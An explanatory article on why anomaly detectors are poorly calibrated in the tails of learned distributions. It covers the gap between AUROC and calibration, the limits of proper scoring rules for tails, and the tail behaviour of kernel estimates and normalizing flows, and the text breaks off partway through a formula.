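# Why anomaly detection is especially vulnerable to miscalibration in the tails of a learned distribution

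## What does an anomaly detector claim when it flags something?

Anomaly detection, also called outlier or novelty detection, is the search for observations that do not fit an established pattern of normal behaviour, such as a card payment unlike its owner's usual purchases, a scratch on a machined part, or a burst of odd network traffic. Labelled anomalies are scarce, and new ones may look nothing like earlier ones, so most methods learn from normal data alone and treat large departures from it as suspect. *A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection* (Ruff, Kauffmann et al., 2020) defines an anomaly as a point in a low-probability region of the distribution of normal data. In most applications that distribution is unknown, so a model has to estimate it from samples, which are scarcest among the rare values the detector has to classify.

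### From normal data to a flag

For example, the operator of a pump with a vibration sensor first collects readings while the pump runs normally. Fitting a model to these readings produces a learned density p(x), an estimate of how probability is spread over possible readings. Most normal readings fall in the bulk of the distribution, and the rare values beyond it make up the tail. Each new reading x then gets an anomaly score, which is higher for more unusual readings. A common choice is the negative logarithm of the learned density, s(x) = −log p(x), which is high where the density is low. The operator picks a threshold, and the detector flags any reading that scores above it.

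Ruff and colleagues make the last step precise with a level α, such as 0.05. Of the many regions that contain 95 per cent of normal data, the smallest consists of all the points whose density exceeds some cut-off, and the detector flags whatever lies outside it. Cutting at low density is a choice, since there are infinitely many ways to split off 5 per cent of a distribution, as Le Lan and Dinh (2021) point out in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*. Some methods learn only an ordering of the points, without estimating the density. The method in *Learning Efficient Anomaly Detectors from K-NN Graphs* (2015) produces a score whose contours approximate the density cut-offs for several levels α at once.

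Whichever route the operator takes, a flag implies that normal data would score this high only with some small probability. The tail probability of a score is the probability that a normal reading scores at least as high. Calculated for an observed score, on the assumption that nothing unusual is present, it is that reading's p-value. The false alarm rate (or false positive rate) is the share of normal readings that a threshold flags. Power is the probability that the threshold catches a real anomaly; machine learning papers usually call it recall, detection rate or true positive rate. Raising α increases both power and false alarms. Ruff and colleagues suggest a high α where a miss would have serious consequences, as in medical diagnosis, and warn against it in monitoring tasks that generate a lot of data.

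An anomaly detector is calibrated if its actual false alarm rate matches its stated one. If the operator sets the threshold for one false alarm in a thousand normal readings, then about one normal reading in a thousand should raise a flag. Tail calibration means that the two rates still match when the threshold is set for one false alarm in a million or even fewer.

The odds that the pump is broken depend on how often pumps break as well as on the p-value, so a p-value of one in a million does not make those odds a million to one. The learned density at a point also differs from a tail probability. One way to get a tail probability is to add up the density over every reading that would score at least as high, which assumes that the model's tail is accurate. Another is to count how often held-out normal readings score that high, which is the idea behind conformal p-values.

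### Ranking is not calibration

Researchers mostly grade detectors on how well they rank anomalies above normal observations, rather than on this claim. The standard measure is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, or AUROC. The curve plots power against the false alarm rate as the threshold varies. The area under it equals the probability that a randomly chosen anomaly scores higher than a randomly chosen normal observation, with ties counting half. A value of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 means the ranking is no better than chance.

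AUROC depends only on how the scores rank anomalies relative to normal cases, so applying any strictly increasing function to the scores leaves it unchanged. *Prefix-Safe Bayesian Belief Tracking for LLM Reasoning Reliability* (2026) proves this by showing that such a function preserves every strict inequality and every tie, so each anomaly–normal pair contributes the same amount as before. The same function can change the Brier score, which averages the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome.

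If we square every p-value from a perfectly calibrated detector, their order stays the same, so AUROC does not change. But a reading with a true p-value of one in a thousand now has a stated p-value of one in a million. An operator who asks for one false alarm per million normal readings will get a thousand, even if the detector's AUROC is 1.

AUROC's insensitivity to calibration is already known. *Receiver operating characteristic (ROC) movies, universal ROC (UROC) curves* (2019) describes AUROC as a measure of "potential" predictive ability for this reason, and *PredictaBoard* (2025) notes in passing that a badly calibrated classifier can still score high on it. Users of the measure often see this property as an advantage. *BUSSARD* (2026), which presents a detector built on a normalizing flow (a neural network that learns a density), adopts AUROC because it does not depend on scale or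 threshold. That is a fair reason when the question is which scores separate the classes, but it leaves someone else to choose the threshold. *Online Anomaly Detection in Surveillance Videos* (2020) criticizes existing video methods for treating the threshold as a design parameter and offering no analytical procedure for choosing it.

*RankShift* (2026) reports a detector for shifts in computer logs, with thresholds set for a 5 per cent false alarm rate. The detector caught only 21.3 per cent of the anomalies in a log set called Thunderbird, despite an AUROC of 0.983. In another, BGL, it caught 76 per cent with an AUROC of just 0.699. The measured false alarm rates were 4.6 and 3.8 per cent, close to the 5 per cent target. Most of the Thunderbird anomalies scored higher than most normal data but lower than the top few per cent of it, where the threshold was.

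Deng (2026), in *Distribution-free false-alarm calibration and chance-corrected spatial evaluation for industrial anomaly detection*, found something similar in factory inspection images. One detector had a mean AUROC of 0.974 but caught 70.7 per cent of point defects at a threshold designed to keep false alarms at or below 10 per cent. Some of the gap between these figures may arise because the AUROC covers every type of anomaly and the recall covers only point defects. The variation across three random splits of the normal images is more informative, because AUROC varied by only about 0.006 while recall ranged from 45.5 to 87.9 per cent. On a second dataset, of magnetic tiles, one detector with the same 10 per cent target had measured false alarm rates of 4.8, 5.2 and 12.3 per cent in three splits.

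Choosing the threshold to reach a given power does not avoid the problem either. In *Benchmark AUC Is Not Deployable Reliability*, Rashidi (2026) set the threshold on surveillance video to catch 90 per cent of anomalous frames, then counted false alarms at ten frames a second. When training and test footage came from the same dataset, AUROC averaged 0.704 and the median was 26,406 false alarms an hour, out of 36,000 frames.

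AUROC is often adequate for choosing between detectors. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of anomaly detectors for reinforcement learning agents, compared it with the false alarm rate at the threshold that catches 95 per cent of anomalies. The same detector did best on both measures for eight of nine kinds of injected anomaly. But stretching the scores doesn't change the second measure either, because its threshold is set using the anomalies themselves. It therefore can't be used to check whether a stated probability is right.

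The largest recent benchmark shows that calibration is a peripheral concern in the field. *Rethinking Weak Supervision in Anomaly Detection* (Yao, Hou and colleagues, 2026) reports more than 700,000 experiments with 36 algorithms on 61 datasets, in settings where labels are few, coarse or wrong. It evaluates the algorithms by AUROC and by the area under the precision–recall curve (AUCPR), where precision is the share of flags that are real anomalies. The paper acknowledges that both are ranking measures, and an appendix checks the calibration of five models on 47 tabular datasets.

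To check calibration, Yao and colleagues used a small labelled validation set to fit a logistic curve that maps each score to a probability of being anomalous. They sorted these probabilities into ten bins of equal width and calculated the expected calibration error, which is the average gap between predicted and observed frequency, weighted by the number of predictions in each bin. This error did not follow the ranking measures. With every training anomaly labelled, a network called DevNet had the lowest calibration error of the five, 0.0235, and an AUCPR of 0.722. TabPFN, a pretrained model for tables, had a much better AUCPR of 0.900 but a worse calibration error of 0.0388.

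So good ranking and good calibration don't always go together on real data. But the check is still far from testing the claim behind a flag. It concerns the probability that an observation is an anomaly, which takes labelled anomalies to estimate, whereas a false alarm rate concerns only normal data. The lowest bin is also wide, running from 0 to 0.1, so if a model gave a probability of one in a million when the truth was one in a thousand, the average would move by less than 0.001.

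### A ten per cent error in scale

Suppose the pump's normal readings, in suitable units, follow a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.1. The learned density is also a Gaussian with mean 0, but its standard deviation is 1. Only the width is wrong, by about a tenth, which is a very good fit by the standards of learned densities. The operator flags any reading above t or below −t.

The stated false alarm rate is the probability that a draw from a standard Gaussian falls outside ±t, while the actual rate is the probability that it falls outside ±t/1.1.

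| Threshold t | Stated false alarm rate | Actual false alarm rate | Actual ÷ stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.96 | 1 in 20 | 1 in 13 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 1 in 370 | 1 in 157 | 2.4 |
| 4 | 1 in 15,800 | 1 in 3,600 | 4.4 |
| 5 | 1 in 1.74 million | 1 in 182,000 | 9.6 |
| 6 | 1 in 507 million | 1 in 20 million | 25 |

With one reading a minute, a threshold of 5 should give a false alarm about every 3.3 years. It gives one about every four months. (Physicists would call this a five-sigma threshold. Sigma restates a p-value as a distance on a Gaussian, and the usual five-sigma figure of about 3 in 10 million counts one side only, half the two-sided rate here.)

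The ratio grows because a Gaussian tail shrinks roughly like exp(−t²/2), and the wrong width changes the number that multiplies t² inside the exponential. For large t the ratio is about 1.1 × exp(0.087 t²). The factor of 1.1 is the error one might naively expect from a ten per cent mistake, and the exponential factor is the additional error that comes from distance. At a threshold of 10 the ratio is above 6,000, and it keeps growing without limit as the threshold rises.

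Ranking the readings does not reveal the problem. Both densities fall steadily as readings move away from zero, so they rank all possible readings in the same order and give the same AUROC.

An absolute measure of calibration is not much better. *Adaptive Conformal Anomaly Detection with Time Series Foundation Models for Signal Monitoring* (2026) defines calibration error as the difference between the actual false positive rate and the stated α, a natural definition that works well for moderate α. In the pump example, this difference is 0.025 at a threshold of 1.96 and about 0.000005 at a threshold of 5. By that measure, calibration improves five-thousandfold between those thresholds, while the relative error gets six times worse. The relative error is what matters to the operator, because it determines how many times more alarms arrive than the budget allowed for.

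An operator who knew the size of the error could correct for it by raising the threshold. A threshold of 5.5 restores the rate that the model predicted at 5, but it also misses more real faults. If a worn bearing produces readings centred on 6 with a standard deviation of 1, the share of them that raise a flag drops from 84 to 69 per cent. However, an operator who knew that the true width was 1.1 would already have used that width in the model.

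Errors in opposite directions do not cancel either. If the true standard deviation were 0.9, the actual rate at a threshold of 5 would be about a twentieth of the stated one. But if 0.9 and 1.1 are equally likely, the average false alarm rate is still 4.8 times the stated rate, because the rate rises much more at 1.1 than it falls at 0.9. *The Future Has Thicker Tails than the Past* (2012) considers a standard deviation that is uncertain by 10 per cent, where the size of that uncertainty is itself uncertain by 10 per cent, and so on. Five layers of uncertainty multiply the probability of exceeding 3 by 2.74 and the probability of exceeding 5 by 146. With 1 per cent at each layer, the multipliers are 1.02 and 1.16, so a sufficiently good estimate of scale does limit the error at five standard deviations. At ten standard deviations, the probability is off by a factor of 7 even with 1 per cent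 at each layer.

Suppose the operator wants only the average vibration level. The sample mean is the same whether the model's standard deviation is 1 or 1.1, but its stated uncertainty is a little too small. With 100 independent readings, the model gives a standard error of 0.10 when the true value is 0.11, so an interval meant to contain the true mean 95 per cent of the time does so 92.5 per cent of the time. Hardly anyone would notice, and the estimate still approaches the true mean as readings accumulate. More readings don't correct the false alarm rate, however, as long as the model's standard deviation stays wrong, and the stated rate becomes less accurate as the threshold gets stricter.

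## Why does fitting a distribution say so little about its tails?

Suppose the pump's operator trains a model on 50,000 normal readings, taken once a minute for about five weeks, and wants a threshold that flags one normal reading in a million. On average, a training set of this size contains 50,000 × 0.000001 = 0.05 readings beyond that threshold, so about 95% of such sets contain none.

| Share of normal readings beyond the threshold | Expected number among 50,000 | Chance of seeing none | Readings needed to measure the share to within about 10 per cent |
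|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 50 | practically nil | 100,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 5 | 0.7 per cent | 1 million |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.5 | 61 per cent | 10 million |
| 1 in 1 million | 0.05 | 95 per cent | 100 million |

The last column assumes the operator needs about 100 readings beyond the threshold, since a count of 100 rare events typically varies by about 10. At one reading a minute, 100 million readings take 190 years.

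A sample with no readings in the tail still puts some limit on the false alarm rate. If the true rate were 1 in 17,000, a sample of 50,000 would have about a 5 per cent chance of containing no such reading, so seeing none is compatible with a rate nearly 60 times the one the operator wants. To estimate rates lower than that, the model has to extrapolate from the readings it has, and the training objective does little to make the extrapolation accurate.

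### Likelihood weights each region by its probability

Developers usually train density models by maximum likelihood: they adjust the model q until the average of log q(x) over the training data is as high as possible. With unlimited data from a true density p, this amounts to minimising the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

KL(p‖q) = ∫ p(x) log[p(x)/q(x)] dx,

which is the average amount by which log q(x) falls short of log p(x). It is zero when q matches p and positive otherwise. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat.

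The factor p(x) weights each disagreement between p and q by how often data fall where they disagree. Suppose a region contains one normal reading in a million, but the model gives it a probability of one in a billion. The log ratio there is log 1000, or about 6.9, and its weight is one millionth. Putting the missing probability in the bulk offsets about a millionth of a nat, so the error adds about 0.000006 nats per reading to the KL divergence. A Gaussian model whose width is wrong by 0.25 per cent has about the same divergence, but that error changes the false alarm rate at a threshold of 6 standard deviations by only about 9 per cent.

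### A bad tail at almost no cost

Overestimating the tail can be cheap too. Let p be the true density, h any other density, however unsuitable, and δ a small number. Mix the two:

q = (1−δ)p + δh.

Since δh is never negative, q(x) is at least (1−δ)p(x) at every x, so log[p(x)/q(x)] is at most −log(1−δ). Averaging over p gives KL(p‖q) ≤ −log(1−δ) for any h, and this bound is roughly δ when δ is small.

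For example, let p be a standard Gaussian and h a standard Cauchy, a bell-shaped distribution with tails that decay only as a power law. With δ = 0.001, the expected loss is at most about 0.001 nats, and is actually nearer 0.00014 because most of the Cauchy's probability overlaps with the Gaussian's. But the probability of falling outside ±6 rises from about 2 in a billion to about 1 in 10,000, which is more than 50,000 times too high.

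A ten per cent error in width, as in the earlier pump example, lowers the expected log-likelihood by 0.0097 nats per observation. That is about 70 times the reduction from the Cauchy contamination, yet the width error changes the false alarm rate at a threshold of 6 by a factor of only 25. Choosing between models by likelihood can therefore favour the one with the worse tail.

The contamination would not show up in a reported test score either. The log density of a standard Gaussian varies across readings with a standard deviation of about 0.7 nats, so an average over 50,000 readings has a standard error of about 0.003 nats, which is more than 20 times the contamination's effect.

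Theis, van den Oord and Bethge (2015) give the same argument with much heavier contamination in *A note on the evaluation of generative models*, and credit it to earlier work by van den Oord and Dambre. Their mixture draws 1 per cent of its samples from a good image model and 99 per cent from white noise. This lowers the log-likelihood of an image by at most log 100, or about 4.6 nats, whereas different models of 32-by-32-pixel images can differ by thousands of nats. The mixture can therefore keep an excellent likelihood even though almost all its samples are noise.

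As Theis and colleagues point out, such a model could still work well for classifying images or filling in missing pixels, because the good component has much higher density at any real image. Its tail probabilities could still be badly wrong, because they are calculated by integrating density over regions where real data rarely fall, and h may supply nearly all of the density there.

The opposite error is also possible. Suppose one normal reading in 10,000 comes from a distribution with a standard deviation of 10 instead of 1, perhaps because the pump has just started from cold. With a threshold of 6, a model fitted to the other readings predicts a false alarm rate of 1 in 507 million, but the true rate is about 1 in 18,000.

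Likelihood can expose this kind of mistake, but only if the test set contains a cold-start reading. A single such reading of 20 adds about 200 nats to the total loss, which raises the average over 10,000 test readings by 0.02. About 37 per cent of test sets of that size contain no readings from the wide component, since 0.9999 to the power of 10,000 is 0.37, and on those the model looks as good as the true distribution. Another 37 per cent contain exactly one cold-start reading, so the assessment of the model's tail depends on that reading alone.

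### Proper scoring rules and elicitability

Likelihood is only one way to grade a distribution against data, so another might do better. Statisticians call such a method a scoring rule. It takes a forecast distribution and an observed outcome and returns a number, with lower numbers being better in the convention used here. A scoring rule is proper if no forecast has a lower expected score than the true distribution, and strictly proper if every other forecast has a higher one. Under a proper scoring rule, forecasters can't expect to improve their score by reporting a distribution they don't believe.

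The negative log density is a strictly proper score, and minimising its average is the same as maximising likelihood. Another popular score, the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), integrates the squared gap between the forecast's cumulative probabilities and a step from 0 to 1 at the observed outcome. The CRPS is even less sensitive than likelihood to a small contamination δ. The contamination raises the expected CRPS by an amount proportional to δ², so cutting δ to a tenth cuts the increase to a hundredth.

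Scores can also evaluate forecasts of a single number, such as the mean, instead of a whole distribution. A functional is a rule that assigns a number to each distribution. It is elicitable if, under some scoring function, only that number gets the best expected score. Squared error elicits the mean, for example, because the mean minimises the expected squared error. The review *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (2025) also lists quantiles as elicitable, but not the variance.

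The variance is not elicitable. If one report is best for each of two distributions, it must also be best for any mixture of them, because the expected score under a mixture is a weighted average of the two expected scores. But a distribution that always gives 0 and one that always gives 10 both have zero variance, and an equal mixture of them has a variance of 25. The variance can still be calculated as the mean of the squares minus the square of the mean, since both means are elicitable.

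### Why no proper score can separate tails

Brehmer and Strokorb (2019), in *Why scoring functions cannot assess tail properties*, asked whether the quantities that describe a tail are elicitable. Their answer covers a class that they call max-functionals. A functional T belongs to it if, for any two distributions F₀ and F₁ and any weight λ strictly between 0 and 1,

T(λF₁ + (1−λ)F₀) = max(T(F₀), T(F₁)).

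The largest possible value of a distribution is a max-functional, and so is the shape parameter ξ of a heavy-tailed distribution, which is larger when the tail decays more slowly. A mixture of one part Cauchy and a million parts Gaussian has the same ξ as a pure Cauchy, because far enough out nearly all the probability comes from the Cauchy. Brehmer and Strokorb show that any functional that respects the ordering of distributions from lighter to heavier tails is a max-functional.

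Unlike the variance, a max-functional passes the test that if two distributions share a value, so do their mixtures. Brehmer and Strokorb therefore needed a new argument, which they give in Theorem 3.3. Suppose some scoring function elicits T. Take two distributions with different values, x₀ = T(F₀) and x₁ = T(F₁), and draw data from a mixture with weight λ on F₁. Let D(λ) be the expected score for reporting x₀ minus the expected score for reporting x₁.

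1. Expectations under a mixture are weighted averages, so D(λ) = (1−λ)D(0) + λD(1), which is a straight line in λ.
2. D(0) is negative, because x₀ is the unique best report for F₀. D(1) is positive, because x₁ is the unique best report for F₁.
3. The line therefore crosses zero somewhere between λ = 0 and λ = 1, and at that λ the two reports have equal expected scores.
4. But the mixture's true value is either x₀ or x₁, so one of them should score strictly better than the other, which is a contradiction.

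The correct report changes abruptly as F₁ is mixed in, while the expected scores change gradually. If F₁ has the heavier tail, adding any amount of it makes x₁ the correct report, but x₀ still has the better expected score when that amount is small enough. The proof also shows that no non-constant functional with finitely many values can be elicited. So no scoring function can elicit even a yes-or-no answer to whether a tail is heavy, as long as the class of distributions includes both heavy-tailed and light-tailed distributions and their mixtures.

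Under mild regularity conditions, no finite set of elicitable quantities is enough to calculate a max-functional such as ξ, so adding further quantities doesn't help as it did for the variance.

One might still hope to score the whole forecast distribution and read the tail off the winner. Brehmer and Strokorb's Section 5 shows that this fails too. Write S(A, B) for the expected score of forecast A when the data come from B. Let G be the true distribution, F one with a heavier tail, and M = λF + (1−λ)G their mixture. If the data came from M, a proper score would rate M at least as well as G, so S(M, M) ≤ S(G, M). Splitting both sides according to where the data come from gives

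(1−λ)S(M, G) + λS(M, F) ≤ (1−λ)S(G, G) + λS(G, F).

Propriety also means that S(M, F) is at least S(F, F). Substituting this and rearranging gives

S(M, G) − S(G, G) ≤ [λ/(1−λ)] × [S(G, F) − S(F, F)].

The left side is the expected penalty for forecasting M when G is true. The last bracket does not depend on λ, so a small enough λ makes the penalty arbitrarily small, while M keeps the heavy tail of F. Other researchers had already found this flaw in the CRPS, including weighted versions designed to emphasise the tail. Brehmer and Strokorb showed that every proper scoring rule with finite expected scores has it.

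The earlier example doesn't meet the finiteness condition, because a Gaussian forecast has an infinite expected log score when the data come from a Cauchy distribution. The bound of −log(1−δ) applies directly to that example.

Using many scoring rules at once, in case one catches what the others miss, does not get around the theorem. In *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts*, Allen, Koh and colleagues (2024) considered a collection of proper scores that together separate a distribution G from every heavier-tailed alternative by some minimum margin. They proved that if any of those alternatives is the truth, the largest penalty in the collection for forecasting G is infinite. Such a collection is useless for ranking imperfect models, because any model with too light a tail gets an infinite penalty, however close it is to the truth.

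### What data can still test

These results concern how a tail behaves in the limit, but an operator needs the false alarm rate at one particular threshold. The probability of exceeding a fixed threshold is elicitable because it is the mean of a variable that equals 1 when a reading exceeds the threshold and 0 otherwise. Any fixed quantile is also elicitable. Brehmer and Strokorb suggest that the results may therefore not be an obstacle in many applications, which use ξ mostly to estimate something less extreme, such as a high quantile.

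Counting extreme readings would reveal the error in the Gaussian model with a thousandth part of Cauchy (δ = 0.001). That model predicts about seven readings outside ±4.5 in a sample of 50,000, while the true Gaussian produces 0.34 on average, so a sample with none would be strong evidence against the model. But if δ is 0.00001, the model predicts 0.41, which is too close to 0.34 to distinguish in a sample of that size. The model's stated rate at a threshold of 6 is still more than 500 times too high.

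So a level is usable only if enough observations exceed it. *Distributional Regression with Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) uses proper scoring rules to evaluate pretrained models for tabular data. It acknowledges among its limitations that models with similar expected scores may have different tails, and that evaluating rare events can require large samples even with a suitable score.

The tail itself can be scored if the threshold rises as the sample grows. In *Scoring Rules with Normalized Upper Order Statistics for Tail Inference*, Bladt and Øhlenschlæger (2026) keep only the largest k observations and divide each by the threshold, which is the (k+1)th largest. If the data have a power-law tail, the distribution of these ratios approaches a Pareto distribution as the threshold rises, and its only parameter is ξ. A proper score applied to the ratios can then distinguish between values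 of ξ.

Their simulations indicate how much data this takes. With a true ξ of 1, they scored the candidates 0.8, 1, 1.2 and 1.5 on 100 simulated samples for each setting. At 1,000 observations, the method showed no clear tendency to settle on the right value as they looked further into the tail. At 100,000, it selected the right value every time for the Fréchet family of distributions. For the Burr family, it did so consistently only when they kept a small fraction of the largest observations.

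This is consistent with Brehmer and Strokorb. The method assumes a power-law tail, and its guarantee applies to a fixed distribution as the sample grows without limit. For any given sample size, a heavy-tailed component can still be so rare that the sample almost certainly contains no draws from it.

### Changing the objective

If ordinary training gives too little weight to rare values, an obvious response is to change the score used in training. The model family usually doesn't contain the true distribution, so the choice of score influences where the errors fall. If the family did contain it, optimising any strictly proper score would recover it given enough data.

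In *Enforcing tail calibration when training probabilistic forecast models*, Wessel, Schillinger and colleagues (2025) trained three kinds of model to forecast UK wind speeds: simple parametric models, neural networks that output the parameters of a distribution, and more flexible generative models. With standard training, none of them, not even the generative models, gave calibrated forecasts of extreme winds. Adding a penalty for tail miscalibration improved calibration for extreme winds but worsened it overall.

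Menon and Williamson (2018), in *A loss framework for calibrated anomaly detection*, designed a loss for anomaly detectors that models the density only where it falls below some level α. An operator who only wants to know how unusual the anomalies are doesn't need an accurate density in the bulk of the distribution, because it is enough to know that the density there is high.

In their simplest version, the model f minimises

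−E[f(X)] + ½∫ f(x)² dx,

where X is a normal observation and the integral runs over all possible data. Completing the square turns this into ½∫(f(x) − p(x))² dx plus a constant, so the best f is the full density p. Menon and Williamson then cap the model's output at α inside the loss:

½∫(min(f(x), α) − p(x))² dx + constant.

The best prediction is still p where p is below α, but any prediction of at least α is equally good where p is above α. A model can therefore use its limited flexibility on the low-density region without having to reproduce the shape of the bulk.

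The remaining difficulty is choosing the density cut-off α. An operator knows what share q of normal readings to flag, but rarely knows which cut-off gives that share. The pinball loss connects the two. It penalises the gap between a guess ρ and an observed value, multiplying the gap by 1−q if the guess is too high and by q if it is too low. The guess that minimises the expected loss is the q-quantile, the value with a share q of the distribution below it.

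Menon and Williamson noticed that the pinball loss already overlaps with a capped density loss. Writing [z]₊ for z when z is positive and 0 otherwise, the pinball loss for z = ρ − f(X) equals [z]₊ − qz. To make use of this, they leave the cap off the squared term, replace α by an adjustable threshold ρ, and minimise

E[ρ − f(X)]₊ + ½∫ f(x)² dx − qρ

over f and ρ together. Raising ρ slightly increases the first term in proportion to the share of normal data that score below ρ, and lowers the last term in proportion to q. The two balance when that share equals q. The result closely resembles the one-class support vector machine, a widely used anomaly detector.

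Menon and Williamson describe their control over q as implicit because the best f for this loss is the smaller of p and ρ. This makes ρ a quantile of the capped density, and it is only bounded by the corresponding quantile of p. They also say that minimising the loss on finite data will not give exact tail densities, though the scores should roughly preserve the order of those densities. They do not claim to improve how fast estimates converge as data accumulate.

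The first term of the loss is still an average over the training data, so minimizing the loss can't make up for missing observations. With 50,000 readings, the share that score below ρ can only change in steps of 1 in 50,000. If the scorer f is fixed and the operator asks for q = one in a million, the loss is minimized when ρ equals the lowest score in the training set. Asking for one in a billion gives the same ρ.

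Lowering α runs into the same limit. As α falls, the loss constrains the model over less of the data space, and at α = 0 every scorer is optimal, as Menon and Williamson note. Their method can shift a model's flexibility from the bulk to the rarest readings in the training set, but beyond those readings the density still depends on the model's architecture.

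## What decides the tail where there are no data?

A kernel density estimate shows in the simplest way how a model fills a region without readings. It puts a small bump, the kernel, on each of the n training readings and averages the bumps:

p(x) = (1/n) Σ K((x − xᵢ)/h)/h,

where K is the shape of the bump and h its width. In the bulk, thousands of bumps overlap and their shape hardly matters. Beyond the last reading only the edges of the bumps remain, so the density falls off as the kernel does.

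Suppose the operator has 50,000 readings from a standard Gaussian, the largest of them 4.1, and sets the bandwidth h to 0.12, about what a common rule of thumb recommends. The true probability of a reading above 6 is one in a billion. A Gaussian kernel puts it at about 10^−61, a flat kernel at exactly zero, and a Cauchy kernel at about 1 in 150. The operator could rule out the Cauchy kernel by counting, because it predicts more than 300 readings above 6 in a sample that has none. But counting can't settle the choice between the Gaussian and flat kernels, and either would give a normal reading of 6 an absurdly small p-value.

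### How a normalizing flow gets its tail

Neural density models depend on their form in the same way, though it is harder to see. A normalizing flow starts from a base distribution that is easy to sample, usually a standard Gaussian, and passes each draw z through an invertible map T with adjustable parameters. The output x = T(z) has the density

q(x) = q₀(T⁻¹(x)) × |det J(x)|,

where q₀ is the base density and J(x) is the matrix of partial derivatives of T⁻¹ at x. This is the change-of-variables formula, and its determinant accounts for stretching. In one dimension, where T stretches the line tenfold, the same probability covers ten times the length, so the density drops to a tenth. Developers build T from a chain of simple layers and train it by maximum likelihood.

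The training readings determine T only where they fall. Farther out, T follows the default behavior of its layers. In a neural spline flow, for example, a layer applies a flexible curve inside a box and a straight line outside it, so the model's tail beyond the box is a rescaled copy of the base distribution's tail.

### A Gaussian stays light-tailed under a Lipschitz map

A map T is Lipschitz if it never stretches a distance by more than some fixed factor L:

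|T(z) − T(z′)| ≤ L|z − z′| for all z and z′.

Such a map can't turn a Gaussian Z into a heavy-tailed distribution, and the proof is short.

1. Setting z′ = 0 gives |T(z)| ≤ |T(0)| + L|z|.
2. So |T(Z)| can exceed x only if |Z| exceeds (x − |T(0)|)/L.
3. Hence P(|T(Z)| > x) ≤ P(|Z| > (x − |T(0)|)/L).

The right side is a Gaussian tail, which shrinks roughly like exp(−x²/2L²), whereas a heavy tail decays more slowly than any exponential. The same argument works in many dimensions if |z| is the length of the vector z.

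If T(0) = 0 and L = 10, the model's probability of a value beyond 100 is at most P(|Z| > 10), or about 10^−23. If the true probability of a value beyond x is x^−3, the true probability at 100 is 10^−6. At one reading a minute, normal data produce such a value about every two years, but under the model it would occur at most once every 10^17 years.

*Tails of Lipschitz Triangular Flows* (Jaini, Kobyzev and colleagues, 2020) proved the result for any light-tailed base and listed five popular designs that it affects: NICE, Real-NVP, MAF, IAF and Glow. Layers in these designs multiply each coordinate by a coefficient and add a shift, and a network computes both from other coordinates. If the coefficient is bounded and the shift is Lipschitz, the output stays light-tailed no matter how many layers the flow has. Most of these designs originally allowed an unbounded exponential coefficient, which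 could produce heavier tails. Jaini and colleagues found that this made training on heavy-tailed data unstable, and that developers use bounded functions instead. *Fat-Tailed Variational Inference with Anisotropic Tail Adaptive Flows* (Liang, Hodgkinson and Mahoney, 2022) extended the list to newer designs, including spline flows and residual flows. Residual flows have to be Lipschitz to guarantee that they are invertible.

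Jaini and colleagues drew 10,000 samples from a two-dimensional Student's t distribution with two degrees of freedom, whose tail probability decays like x^−2, and trained a Real-NVP flow on half of them. They estimated a tail shape parameter ξ of 0.81 for the target but only 0.15 for both the flow and its Gaussian base. On test data, the average log-likelihoods of the flow and the true density differed by only 0.13 nats.

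The theorem puts no limit on L, so a flow could still match a heavy tail out to any threshold an operator chooses. For the x^−3 tail, with T(0) = 0, L would have to be at least 20 to match the probability beyond 100, 164 for 1,000 and 1,400 for 10,000. But the map has to keep getting steeper where there are hardly any readings to train on.

A polynomial map is not Lipschitz and can give a Gaussian a heavier tail, but Liang and colleagues proved that it cannot produce a power law. Jaini and colleagues found that a polynomial flow could learn the heavy tail in their experiment. Both results can be right because some heavy tails still decay faster than any power of x. The cube of a Gaussian has such a tail. It exceeds 100 in size with probability 3.5 in a million, not far from the 1 in a million of an x^−3 tail. At 1,000, its probability is about 10^−23, compared with 10^−9 for the power law.

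### Heavier base distributions

If the map preserves the tail of the base, one fix is to use a base with a heavier tail. Jaini and colleagues replaced the Gaussian with a Student's t distribution and trained its degrees of freedom ν together with the map. The tail of the t distribution decays like x^−ν, and the distribution approaches a Gaussian as ν grows. In the experiment above, the estimated ξ of the trained flow rose from 0.15 to 0.80. But the value of ν is now critical, because Liang and colleagues showed that, under some extra smoothness conditions, a Lipschitz flow can't change the exponent of a power-law base either.

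The drawback is that extreme values now pass through the network during training. Hickling and Prangle (2024), in *Flexible Tails for Normalizing Flows*, measured the harm on a very simple task. They trained a small network on 5,000 examples to predict a target equal to one of its 50 inputs plus noise of variance 1, so the best possible mean squared error was 1. With nearly Gaussian inputs (ν = 30), the median error over five trials was 1.08. With Cauchy inputs (ν = 1), it was 55.8, and the error in the worst trial reached about 6,600.

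A single ν also gives every direction the same tail, but a pump's vibration may have a heavy tail and its temperature a light one. Liang and colleagues therefore gave each coordinate its own ν, which they call an anisotropic base. On insurance claims, the average log-likelihood was −1.88 with a Gaussian base, −1.66 with a shared ν and −1.60 with separate ones. On daily returns of five industry portfolios, it was −4.703 with a shared ν and −4.699 with separate ones, and the difference is well within the standard error of 0.02. So in these two cases, most of the gain came from using a heavy-tailed base rather than from giving each coordinate its own ν.

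Flows mix coordinates, so it is also hard to keep their tails separate. Suppose A has tail probability x^−2 and B has x^−5, and a layer outputs B + 0.01A. B exceeds 100 with probability 10^−10, but 0.01A exceeds 100 whenever A exceeds 10,000, which has probability 10^−8. Adding one per cent of A therefore makes the tail at 100 about a hundred times too heavy, and the ratio keeps growing farther out. Han, Hwang and Chang (2025) proved more generally, in *Stick-Breaking Mixture Normalizing Flows with Component-Wise Tail Adaptation for Variational Inference*, that when independent coordinates with power-law tails mix, the output takes on the heaviest tail among those that influence it. Layers that shuffle the coordinates, which developers add to make flows more expressive, spread that tail further.

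Han and colleagues fitted an anisotropic flow to a distribution with one Gaussian coordinate and one whose tail decays like x^−3. They started the base close to the right answer, at ν = 30 and ν = 3. After training, the flow's upper tail was still too heavy in the Gaussian coordinate, and its 99.9th percentile was too low in the other. Scarce data can't explain these errors, because the flow was trained by variational inference, which uses a formula for the target density instead of samples from it.

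### A tail added in the last layer

Hickling and Prangle keep the Gaussian base and put the heavy tail in a final layer that is not Lipschitz, so no network has to process extreme inputs. For each coordinate, the layer computes

R(z) = μ + σ(s/λ)[erfc(|z|/√2)^(−λ) − 1],

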